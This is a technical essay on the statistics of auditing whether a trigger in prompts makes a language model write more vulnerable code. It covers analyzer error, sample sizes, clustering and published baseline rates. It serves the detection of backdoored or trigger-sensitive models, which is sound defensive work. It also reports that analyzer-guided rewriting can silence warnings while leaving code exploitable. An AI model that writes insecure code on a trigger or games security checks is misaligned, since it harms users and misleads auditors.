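In 1954 the biostatistician Irwin Bross asked how classification mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses, affect the usual significance tests. Edwards and colleagues credit him with first showing that errors at the same rates in both groups leave the false alarm risk unchanged but always lower the power. In 1965 Mote and Anderson extended the result on power to tables with more than two groups or outcomes.

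The formula for attenuation by J also dates from this period. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) takes it from a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb, who also published tables of multipliers for the sample size. The 1968 paper extends it to cover mistakes about which group a person belongs to. If half of the people belong to each group and every kind of error occurs 10% of the time, the observed difference falls to 64% of the true one, compared with 80% when only the diagnoses contain errors. An auditor knows which prompts contained the trigger, so the simpler 1956 formula is enough.

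Using the analyzer's known error rates to calculate the true rates from the observed ones does not regain the lost power, although Gullen and colleagues also suggested that it would, without a larger sample. Dividing the observed difference by J restores its size on average, but it also divides the standard error by J. The difference is still the same number of standard errors from zero, so the test is no more likely to detect it. The correction gives a better estimate of the rise, but the auditor still needs 5,393 completions per arm.

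Lower power also makes a positive result less trustworthy, even though the false alarm risk stays at 5%. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* (Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter, 2014) makes this point about studies that test many doubtful hypotheses. Suppose one in ten suspected triggers raises the vulnerability rate by five points and the others have no effect. With 1,531 correctly labeled completions per arm, about 36% of the significant differences would be false. Using the analyzer's flags instead would raise that share to about 58%, because the test would detect fewer real effects but produce just as many false positives.

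Equal errors are more dangerous when the auditor wants to show that a trigger is harmless. Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated trials meant to show that a new vaccine is no worse than the existing one. The simulated new vaccine had a 25% higher infection risk, which the trials should have missed only 2.5% of the time. When the infection test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, 27.8% of trials missed the higher risk at a baseline risk of 8%, and 96.8% missed it at a baseline risk of 2%. Nearly all of the increase in misses came from false positives, which occur in both groups and pull the ratio of the two risks toward one.

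A code auditor can easily make the same mistake by clearing a trigger whenever the 95% confidence interval for the difference in flag rates stays below five points. If the true rise is exactly five points, the expected difference in flag rates is only 2.5 points. With 5,393 completions per arm, the auditor would wrongly clear the trigger in about 80% of audits. To keep that risk at 2.5%, the auditor has to set the limit for the difference in flag rates at J times five points.

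### Rises that the analyzer cannot detect

As J approaches zero, the required number of completions grows without limit. At J = 0, the analyzer flags sound code as often as vulnerable code, so the flag rate doesn't depend on the vulnerability rate and no sample size can reveal a rise. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same flag-rate equation for language models that judge other models' answers, and excludes the J = 0 case because such a judge's verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, a rise in the vulnerability rate lowers the flag rate.

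A J near zero can occur in practice. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) compared analyzer warnings with live exploits on web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Of the 166 working applications, 41.0% were exploitable, compared with 38.6% of those the analyzer flagged. This corresponds to a J of about −0.03, plus or minus roughly 0.15 (own calculation, treating the applications as independent). The most common warning was about a network setting that the tasks required, so the result may not apply to other kinds of code.

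A good average J does not guarantee that the analyzer will detect the effect of a trigger. The analyzer may catch 60% of all vulnerable completions but far fewer of the ones that the trigger adds. If Se_a is its sensitivity to those, and the trigger leaves the other completions alone, the expected difference in flag rates is

(Se_a + Sp − 1)·Δ

If Se_a is 20% instead of 60%, a five-point rise in the vulnerability rate moves the flag rate by only half a point, and detecting it takes about 132,500 completions per arm. If the analyzer has no rule for the added weakness, it flags the affected completions only as often as sound code, here 10% of the time, and the flag rate does not rise.

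This is a realistic worry because analyzers detect some weaknesses much better than others. According to Lunghi and colleagues, they mainly detect local patterns, such as a call to a dangerous function, and miss most flaws in program logic, authentication and configuration. A trigger that made the model leave out permission checks could therefore do a lot of harm without changing the flag rate.

Different analyzers also have different blind spots. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ code, attributes the differences between the results of CodeQL and another analyzer, Snyk Code, to their different rules. *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training models to write safer code, reports flag rates from CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru for the same four models. CodeQL flagged 3.2% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, a gap of 2.9 points. With CodeGuru the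 rates were 5.2% and 5.9%, a gap of only 0.7 points, so an auditor comparing these two models could reach different conclusions depending on the tool.

For a trigger audit, the relevant figure is therefore the analyzer's sensitivity to the suspected weakness. An auditor who suspects a particular weakness can collect or write examples of it and count how many the analyzer flags. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor has only the average sensitivity to plan with, and a negative result gives little evidence about weaknesses outside the analyzer's rules.

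### Errors that differ between the arms

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyzer wrongly flags sound code at the same rate in both arms. A trigger can make these rates differ by changing the code's style, length or libraries. Statisticians call a difference in sensitivity or specificity between the arms *differential error*.

Suppose the trigger has no effect on security, so 40% of completions are vulnerable in both arms, but the analyzer's specificity is 90% in the baseline arm and 88% in the trigger arm. The analyzer flags 30% of the baseline completions. In the trigger arm, it wrongly flags an extra 2% of the sound completions, which make up 60% of the code, so the flag rate is 31.2%. The auditor sees a false rise of 1.2 points, and correcting for the baseline arm's J of 0.5 would double it to 2.4 points.

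A larger sample makes a false finding more likely. With 1,531 completions per arm, the test would report a difference in about 11% of audits instead of the planned 5%. With 5,393 per arm it would do so in 27%, and with about 23,100 in 80%. The confidence interval narrows around 1.2 points, so the false rise looks more convincing as the sample grows. Differential error is therefore a more serious problem for a large audit than equal errors, which the auditor can compensate for by collecting more completions.

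If each arm has its own sensitivity and specificity, the expected difference in flag rates is

p2′ − p1′ = J·Δ + (Se2 − Se1)·p2 + (Sp1 − Sp2)·(1 − p2)

where J is the baseline arm's value. The two added terms can create a rise or hide one. In the running example, a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 54.4% in the trigger arm would cancel the five-point rise completely.

Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, found that false positive rates, and above all the difference between them in the two groups, caused most of the bias in comparisons based on medical screening. This is probably because most people screened are healthy, so the formula gives the difference in false positive rates a weight (1 − p2) close to one and the difference in sensitivity a weight (p2) close to zero. With code that is vulnerable 40% of the time, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4,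 so differences in sensitivity matter almost as much.

Small changes in the code a model writes can produce a two-point difference in specificity. If each line of sound code has the same small chance of setting off a false positive, and the analyzer leaves 90% of sound completions unflagged, making those completions 20% longer lowers the figure to about 88%. A change in the type of program can have a similar effect. The network warning that Lunghi and colleagues encountered appears when a web server accepts connections from any address. If a trigger led the model to write a complete server more often instead of a bare function, this rule would raise more flags even when the setting was harmless.

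Lunghi and colleagues also show that code can raise fewer analyzer warnings without becoming more secure. On a set of Python tasks called RiskyPy, they passed analyzer warnings to the model so that it could rewrite its code. The share of programs that worked and raised no warning increased significantly in all 12 comparisons between an analyzer-guided method and ordinary generation, but the share that worked and were secure increased significantly in only two. For Qwen2.5-72B, one method raised the share of working programs without warnings from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share of working and secure programs fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

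This evidence has two limits. First, a language model judged which programs were secure. It agreed with each of two human experts on more than 70% of a sample, but the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. Second, the methods directly targeted the analyzer's warnings, which an ordinary trigger word does not. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes how analyzers used in such methods can reward superficial rewrites that silence a warning but leave the code exploitable. The closest parallel in a trigger audit is a prompt that asks for secure or compliant code, which might lead the model to avoid the patterns that analyzers flag without making the code any safer.

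Random assignment only partly protects an audit from differential error. Lee and colleagues consider such error less likely to bias a randomized trial, because chance spreads the patients' characteristics evenly across both groups. An auditor can similarly send the same tasks to both arms, which removes any bias from the mix of tasks. But the trigger acts before the model writes the code, so it can still change the features of the code that cause analyzer errors.

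The auditor can at least calculate how much differential error would explain a result. If the flag rate rises from 30% to 32.5%, a specificity 4.2 points lower in the trigger arm would account for the whole rise. To detect a 4.2-point difference in specificity with 80% power, the auditor would need reference labels for about 957 sound completions per arm, and finding them would require reviewing about 1,600 completions per arm by hand. That is slightly more than the 1,531 per arm needed to detect the five-point rise without any analyzer.

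## Repeated completions, paired tasks and the number of tasks needed

An auditor who needs thousands of completions rarely has thousands of coding tasks. It is easier to write a hundred tasks and send each one to the model many times. The formula for comparing two vulnerability rates assumes that completions are independent, but completions of the same task tend to resemble one another. To isolate the effect of repetition, we again assume that every label is correct.

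Suppose a model almost always writes vulnerable code when asked for a login page and almost never when asked to sort a list. After one completion of the login task, the next nine will mostly repeat the same result. An auditor would therefore learn much more about the model's vulnerability rate across tasks from one completion of each of ten tasks than from ten completions of the login task.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

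Each task has its own true vulnerability rate p_i, and the average of these rates over all tasks is the overall rate p. The variance of a single completion's score, p(1 − p), has two parts. One is the variance of p_i between tasks, and the other is the chance variation among completions of the same task. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share that lies between tasks:

ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)]

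If all tasks have the same vulnerability rate, ρ is 0 and repeated completions are as informative as completions of new tasks. If the completions of each task are either all vulnerable or all not vulnerable, ρ is 1 and a second completion of a task adds no information.

With K completions per task, the variance of a task's observed rate is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K], because averaging reduces only the chance variation within the task. With K independent completions it would be p(1 − p)/K. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

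design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ

With ten completions per task and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so ten completions of one task provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones. If the two arms use different tasks, the running example needs about 8,420 completions per arm instead of 1,531, drawn from 842 tasks. With one completion per task, it would need 1,531 tasks per arm, so the nine extra completions per task reduce the number of tasks needed by less than half. Even with unlimited completions, the auditor would still need 766 tasks per arm. These figures, and those for code audits below, are the writer's own arithmetic.

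Ignoring the clustering also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 153 tasks per arm and ten completions per task, running the ordinary test on all 1,530 completions in each arm raises that risk from 5% to about 40%.

For a fixed number of completions, spreading them over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate of a rate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. With 400 completions in total, four from each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 from each of ten.

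### Measured values of ρ

Several groups have measured ρ for the correctness of a model's answers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Under the more detailed prompt, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with consistent settings, and the median was 0.74. On average, a model's runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems.

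*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed every attempt at 83 tasks and solved 10 every time. Variation within tasks made up 34% of total variance, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.66. Mustahsan and colleagues found ρ values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test that requires tools and several steps of reasoning.

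None of these studies measured vulnerability, for which ρ may be different. A model that uses the same insecure function in every completion raises ρ, while a model that includes an input check in some completions of a task but not others lowers it. An auditor should therefore estimate ρ in a pilot with at least two completions per task. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict ρ on the other half, the average error was about 0.1.

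ρ also depends on the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. A low temperature makes completions of one task more alike, but this doesn't make the audit more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance in the difference lay between questions. At 0.8, most of it lay between answers to the same question, yet the total was about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn variance that repetition would remove into variance that it can't. The change may also alter the rate that the auditor wants to measure.

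For the running example we assume a ρ of 0.5. This is lower than most of the values for programming tasks, though Zhou and colleagues measured theirs at a low temperature. It also agrees with Wang's finding, across many tests, that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, for which ρ is exactly 0.5.

### Sending every task to both arms

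Using every task in both arms recovers much of the precision lost to clustering. A login task then raises the vulnerability rate of both arms, so the difference between them doesn't depend on which arm got more login tasks.

For each task, the auditor subtracts the observed rate without the trigger from the observed rate with it. These differences vary from task to task for two reasons. First, the trigger may raise the rate more on some tasks than on others. Write ω for the standard deviation of the true rise across tasks. Second, the completions vary by chance. Within a task, a single completion has an average variance of p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Averaging K completions divides this by K, and subtracting one arm from the other doubles it. The variance of one task's difference is therefore

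ω² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/K

The remaining steps are the same as for independent completions, with tasks in place of completions:

tasks needed = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [ω² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/K] / Δ²

In the running example, with p set to the baseline rate of 40%, ρ = 0.5 and K = 10, the chance term is 0.024. If the trigger adds exactly five points on every task, ω is zero and the auditor needs about 76 tasks. If ω is 15 points, ω² adds 0.0225 and the number rises to 146. Using each arm's own rate instead of the baseline for p would add only a task or two. An ω of 15 points would arise, for example, if the trigger raised the rate by 50 points on one task in ten and had no effect on the rest, an average rise of five points.

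The 146 tasks, each completed 10 times in each arm, produce 2,920 completions in total. If each arm used different tasks, still with 10 completions per task, the comparison would require 1,684 tasks and 16,840 completions.

| Completions per task and arm (K) | Tasks needed, uniform rise | Tasks needed, ω = 15 points | Total completions, ω = 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 754 | 825 | 1,650 |
| 2 | 377 | 448 | 1,792 |
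| 5 | 151 | 222 | 2,220 |
| 10 | 76 | 146 | 2,920 |
| 20 | 38 | 109 | 4,360 |
| 50 | 16 | 86 | 8,600 |

A higher ρ means that the auditor needs more tasks when the arms use different tasks, but fewer when both arms use the same tasks, because less chance variation remains after subtraction. If ω stayed the same, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.74 would reduce the 146 tasks to 110.

The formula is a special case of one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lets the two models differ in their chance variation and in the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, ω² of 1/9 and a variance within questions of 1/6 for each model, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6%.

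Miller's formula is correct, but the value of 1/9 used in it appears to be a mistake. Miller derives that value from two sets of scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and correlate with each other at 0.5, but the variance of their difference is then 1/12. With 1/12, raising K to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9% to 6.8%, and Miller's rule-of-thumb example needs 727 questions instead of 969.

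### Are repeated completions worth their cost?

Published advice on repetition looks contradictory. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval of a model's score by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Wang recommends averaging over many answers because it can greatly increase power. In an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can distinguish two models with scores near 50% only if they differ by about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

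These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhou and colleagues' calculation concerns a single model's score, which depends heavily on how hard the sampled problems are. Wang's concerns the difference between two models on the same problems, where most of the effect of problem difficulty cancels out. A trigger audit compares a model with itself, so Wang's result is more relevant.

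How much repetition helps then depends on ω, and there is little evidence about its size. In Wang's comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error due to questions was about a sixth of that due to repeated answers. The same ratio in the running example would make ω about 8 points. Zhou and colleagues note that with 99 problems they can't reliably detect a prompt effect smaller than about 5 points, which suggests an ω of roughly 10 points between their two prompts.

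The spread can also be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether models repair R scripts better when each review comment quotes the code it refers to. Seven models attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each form of feedback. The published detectable effects imply that ω for correctness was about 4 points for Claude Sonnet and about 43 points for qwen3-coder, whose average gain was 26 points. The quoted code made a great difference on some of qwen3-coder's tasks and none on others.

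The best K also depends on the relative cost of tasks and completions. If writing a task costs as much as c completions, the cheapest design has

K = √(c × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / ω²)

If ω is 15 points, ten completions per task in each arm are best when a task costs about as much as 19 completions. An auditor who can take tasks from a large collection at almost no cost should use more tasks and draw only one or two completions for each. Even then, a pilot needs at least two completions per task to separate ω from chance variation.

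### The minimum number of tasks

More completions reduce only the second term of the variance. As K grows, the formula approaches a minimum number of tasks:

minimum tasks = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × ω² / Δ²

If ω is 15 points, detecting a five-point rise with 80% power requires at least about 71 tasks, no matter how many completions each task has. Power can't exceed about 65% with 50 tasks or about 45% with 30. The minimum number of tasks grows with the square of ω, from 32 at 10 points to 283 at 30 points.

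The trigger that affects one task in ten shows the reason most clearly. With unlimited completions, the auditor knows the exact rise on every task in the sample. But a sample of 30 tasks might contain six affected tasks or only one, and about 4% of samples will contain none. The average rise in the sample is therefore a poor estimate of the average over all tasks the auditor could have chosen.

Using close to the minimum number of tasks also requires many completions. With 80 tasks, the auditor would need 81 completions per task in each arm, or 12,960 in all, more than four times the 2,920 needed with 146 tasks.

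The original sample size calculation in Lamberti's study treated repeated pairs of runs as independent and gave a requirement of at most 92 pairs per model. The study collected 468 per model, but the paired differences for qwen3-coder's correctness had an intraclass correlation of 0.95 within tasks, giving a design effect of 12.4. The 468 pairs were therefore equivalent to about 38 independent ones, hardly more than the number of tasks. Lamberti reports this, notes that no calculation had determined the number of tasks, and concludes that more tasks would have raised the power but more repetitions would not.

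Tasks can also be too similar to count as separate. If an auditor writes ten versions of a login page, a trigger that affects one version will probably affect the others, so the ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. An auditor with many variants of each task should treat each task's variants as one unit.

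### Claims about only the tested tasks

No minimum number of tasks applies if the auditor claims only that the trigger raises the vulnerability rate on the tasks in the test. The true rises on those tasks are then fixed, and only the completions vary by chance, so ω² drops out of the formula. In the running example, any combination that gives about 754 completions per arm is enough, such as 20 tasks with 38 completions each. The rise being tested is then the average over those 20 tasks.

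This narrower claim is sometimes all the auditor needs. A company may care only about a fixed list of prompts that its own software sends. If the trigger is something that should make no difference, such as the customer's region, a rise on 20 tasks is enough to show that it does make a difference. The result doesn't show how much vulnerable code the trigger causes in ordinary use, because its effect may differ on other tasks.

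It is a mistake to test for an effect on the chosen tasks and report the result as an average effect over all possible tasks. Suppose a trigger raises the rate on some tasks and lowers it on others, so that its average effect over all possible tasks is zero but ω is 15 points. An auditor who draws 76 tasks with ten completions per arm and ignores ω will wrongly report an average effect in about 16% of audits. With 50 completions per task, the share rises to about 41%, because the extra completions make the estimate more precise for the chosen tasks and the auditor treats it as equally precise for tasks in general.

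Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs on 99 problems as if the runs were independent and computed an ordinary confidence interval. The median interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems.

Even the broad claim holds only for tasks like those the auditor sampled. An auditor who writes 146 web programming tasks can generalize to similar web programming tasks, but not to code for industrial controllers.

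### Tasks that are always or never vulnerable

Many tasks may show no variation. If the model writes vulnerable code in every completion of a task, the trigger can't raise the rate further. If the model never writes vulnerable code for a task, with or without the trigger, the difference is zero. Such tasks use up completions and add almost nothing to the auditor's ability to detect a rise.

If 80% of the tasks behave this way, as in Zhou and colleagues' data on correctness, the outcome is uncertain on only about 29 of 146 tasks. If the trigger affects only those, it must raise their rate by an average of 25 points to raise the overall rate by five. A very high ρ therefore helps a paired audit less than the formula suggests, because the remaining tasks must account for the whole rise and ω grows.

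The auditor can use a pilot to replace some of these tasks. Tasks that are always vulnerable are safe to drop when only a rise matters, but the auditor should be more cautious about dropping tasks that are never vulnerable. A trigger may introduce a flaw in them, and such a change is easy to detect against a baseline of zero. A few completions also can't establish that a task is always vulnerable, since a task with a true rate of 80% will produce five vulnerable completions out of five about a third of the time.

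After dropping tasks, the auditor needs fresh completions for the final comparison, as in any audit that uses earlier results to choose tasks. The auditor can then make a claim only about the kind of task that remains.

### Which analysis fits the design

When each task has one completion per arm, McNemar's test is the standard choice. It ignores tasks with the same outcome in both arms and compares how many were vulnerable only with the trigger to how many were vulnerable only without it. In the first row of the table above, with a uniform rise, about 110 of the 754 tasks would be vulnerable only with the trigger and about 73 only without it, and the test would ignore the other 571. If the trigger had no effect, the two counts would differ only by chance. The software library by Chandrahas calculates the p-value exactly when fewer than 25 tasks have different outcomes in the two arms, and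 uses an approximation otherwise.

McNemar's test doesn't suit repeated completions. Pairing completions by order would produce ten pairs per task, which the test would wrongly treat as independent. The simplest alternative is to average each task's completions in each arm, subtract, and analyze one difference per task. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It already includes ω, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate ω separately for the test.

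A *sign-flip permutation test* uses the same differences without assuming they follow a bell curve. It reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With very few tasks, any test can detect only large effects. Lamberti notes that six tasks can't give a p-value below 0.031, even if all six differences point the same way. The smallest effect that six tasks can detect with 80% power is 1.42 standard deviations of the differences, while the bell-curve formula gives 1.14. With 36 tasks, the formula underestimates the smallest detectable effect by only about 3%.

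To compute a confidence interval, the auditor can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recomputes the average rise. Each drawn task must keep all its completions from both arms. In simulations of single-model scores by Zhou and colleagues, intervals from resampling whole problems contained the true average in about 94 to 96% of cases, close to the intended 95%. Intervals that pooled all runs contained it in only 60 to 72%.

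*Mixed models* analyze individual completions while also estimating the variation between tasks. They are useful when some tasks have more completions than others or when the auditor wants to account for features such as the programming language. For a claim about tasks in general, the model must let both the baseline rate and the effect of the trigger vary by task. A model that lets only the baseline vary assumes that ω is zero, and its confidence interval will be too narrow if the trigger affects tasks differently. Lamberti fitted mixed models with both kinds of variation as a check on the task-level tests, and the two methods led to the same decision in all 26 comparisons of the main experiment. Lamberti based the conclusions on the simpler task-level tests because the mixed models' assumptions about the errors did not hold.

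## Surveys of generated code: how high and how variable baseline rates are

Published surveys of generated code, the natural source for a first guess at the baseline rate, report rates from under 1% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from which tasks the researchers chose and how they labeled the code, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Recent measurements

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Qwen3-4B, on 1,350 prompts in nine programming languages. The prompts imitate three situations likely to lead to insecure code: vague requirements, missing details about where the software will run, and requests that conflict with good security practice. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 6,750 completions per model. Experts labeled the code with help from static analyzers and GPT-5. More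 than 56% of each model's completions were vulnerable. The rate varied by situation, from 52% for conflicting requests to 66% for vague ones. Because the researchers chose risky situations, these rates are probably higher than those for ordinary requests.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers and ran experiments of their own, one of which gives a baseline of 45%. This figure doesn't describe code written from a plain-language request. The researchers showed six models 200 C and C++ functions from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, in either the vulnerable or the repaired version, and examined the code that the models then wrote. They concluded that seeing vulnerable code doesn't make models write more of it, since the increases of 1.0% to 5.5% were not statistically significant. But with 200 functions per group, an ordinary comparison from a 45% baseline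 has 80% power only for rises of about 14 points or more. (This figure and the sample sizes below are the writer's own arithmetic.)

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reports a similar baseline. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the company tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. For the previous edition, it chose completion tasks with a known potential for vulnerabilities and labeled the results with its own static analyzer, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The company's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gives an average failure rate of 44%, with individual models between 32% and 50%. That average covers more than 100 models over four rounds of testing. The announcement also gives failure rates of 47% for large models and 49% for medium and small ones, which can't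 average out to 44%, so these figures must cover a different set of results.

Other studies widen the range. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) and an experiment by Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) in *The Language of Security* both took their prompts from LLMSecEval, a public collection of 150 security-relevant requests. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked three assistants for office automation scripts.

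| Study | Models and tasks | Source of the labels | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Broken by Default* | 7 models, 500 prompts | Formal verification | 48% to 62%, by model |
| *Security of LLM-generated Code* | 7 assistants, 81 Python prompts | CodeQL and GPT-4o | At least 73% |
| Cicalese and colleagues, Python | 3 open models, 150 prompts | CodeQL | 37% to 41%, by model |
| Cicalese and colleagues, C | 3 open models, 150 prompts | CodeQL | 0.7% to 1.4%, by model |
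| Kahn and Hastings | 3 assistants, 3 tasks | Claude Code | 100% (9 of 9 scripts) |

The denominator is all completions, except that Cicalese and colleagues count only code that CodeQL could analyze.

The measured rate can depend heavily on how the code is labeled. The two studies with LLMSecEval prompts both report on Python code, but one rate is almost twice the other. They tested different models, but the second judge, GPT-4o, probably explains part of the gap. The 100% in the last row reflects the reviewer more than the scripts. Kahn and Hastings asked Claude Code to explain each issue it found and to list no more than five per script, and it returned the maximum, 45 issues for nine scripts. Because every script was already labeled vulnerable, no trigger could raise this rate.

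All of these tasks come from researchers or vendors interested in security. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead searched real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for known insecure patterns. They report weak random number generation in 0.47% of the code where it could occur and problems with hash functions or encryption in 20.61%. The models are now old, and each figure covers only one kind of weakness. Still, these rates are low enough that a benchmark's baseline may not resemble the rate in everyday use.

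### Languages and weakness classes

The language with the worst results differed across four studies. In Veracode's tests, Java had the highest failure rate, at 70%, compared with 37% for Python. In Cicalese and colleagues' data, Python had the highest rate, at about 41%, compared with about 9% for Java. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran security tests on code from 32 models in five languages and found the highest rate in C for most models. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) analyzed 2,000 samples in four languages and found the most weaknesses in JavaScript.

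The rankings disagree partly because the tasks differ and partly because analyzers cover some languages better than others. Cicalese and colleagues suggest that CodeQL's wider coverage of Python contributed to its high rate. The clearest example is C, where CodeQL flagged about 1% of the generated programs in their experiment, while an earlier formal verification study cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues found at least 62% of 331,000 generated programs vulnerable. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 8.90% of its human-written C samples, but that rate doesn't settle which figure is more plausible.

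Failure rates vary even more between weakness classes within a single study. Veracode reports rates of 13% for cryptographic algorithms, 17% for SQL injection, 85% for cross-site scripting (letting an attacker's script into a web page) and 88% for log injection (letting an attacker forge log entries). Most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested also still wrote code vulnerable to log injection. They found that newer models were safer overall, but that the newest proprietary models had become worse at avoiding some memory and integer weaknesses. Upgrading a model can therefore raise the baseline for the weakness being audited even if it lowers the average.

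These class rates also give a rough value for ρ, the share of the variance that lies between tasks. If Veracode's four classes each contain the same number of tasks, the differences between the class averages alone account for about 51% of the total variance. This suggests that ρ for vulnerability on a mixed set of tasks is at least as high as the 0.5 that the running example assumed from correctness data.

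### Variation within tasks and between tasks

Language, weakness class and prompt wording are fixed for a given task, so they affect the differences between tasks. Completions of one task vary because of sampling, and the temperature controls how much they vary. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word.

Without that randomness, nearly every task is either always or never vulnerable. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, drew three completions per prompt at this setting and got mixed verdicts in only 2 of 324 cases, which puts ρ close to 1.

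Temperature can also change the vulnerability rates of the tasks themselves, and studies disagree about the direction. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that lowering temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 improved a security-tuned model's score for secure and working code by 11.77%. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code* (2025), higher temperatures made code more secure, by 38.2 points on average. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* found that temperature changed the vulnerability rates, but that poorly written prompts were riskier at every setting. The auditor should run both arms at the temperature that real users get.

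With one completion per prompt, chance variation can't be distinguished from an effect of wording. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared two versions of a prompt for each of six applications and found a difference in the same direction all six times. Its author makes no causal claim, because each version produced only one application, and plans at least five per version for the next study. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) sampled three solutions per task to check whether a model's rates were stable.

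Matching individual completions can mislead, even with repetition. Ma and colleagues added security guidance to their prompts, matched each new completion with an old one, and counted a "regression" when the old one was secure and the new one was vulnerable. For conflicting requests, up to 19% of pairs were regressions, although the overall vulnerability rate fell from 52% to 40%. If the tasks had similar rates, chance alone would produce about that many regressions (0.48 × 0.40), even if the guidance made no task less safe.

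The model and the labeling method shift the vulnerability rates of many tasks at once. If both stay the same, they add no variation between the baseline and trigger arms, but if either differs between the arms, the auditor can't separate the effect of that change from the trigger's.

### Removing one phrase from a prompt

Cicalese and colleagues tested whether small changes in wording affect security. They used a parser to split each of the 150 LLMSecEval prompts into grammatical phrases, then deleted one phrase at a time to make 4,320 variants. Three open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote one program each in C, Java and Python for every original and variant, and the researchers labeled the programs with CodeQL.

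For Python, the vulnerability rate rose from 40.7% on the originals to 45.5% on the variants with Qwen, from 38.0% to 45.2% with Phi-4, and from 37.3% to 39.1% with Athene. The paper's text describes the Python variants as less vulnerable, but its published counts show the reverse. Qwen's 4.8-point difference is almost exactly the rise in the running example, and it appeared without any trigger. This design can't establish a difference that small, because 150 originals with one completion each measure the baseline only to within about eight points either way.

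The paper's main findings are about how the vulnerability rate varied with the phrase deleted. Among types of phrase, those built on words such as "how", which often state a condition, had the highest rates in Python, between 70% and 85% (19 to 23 vulnerable programs out of 27 per model). The phrase's position seemed to matter even more. In Java, rates were highest for deletions from the first sentence, while in Python they rose with each later sentence and reached 100% for some positions.

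This climb may have little to do with the deletions. Only prompts with at least six sentences can lose a phrase from the sixth, so the later positions contain only long prompts, which may describe riskier programs. Athene's 87.5% rate for the eighth sentence could represent 7 vulnerable programs out of 8, and all eight variants could come from a single prompt. Long prompts also supply more variants because they have more phrases, which alone could raise the variants' overall rate above that of the originals. The researchers saw the same trends when they repeated part of the experiment with three completions per prompt. Repetition can't remove this bias, but comparing each variant with its own original would.

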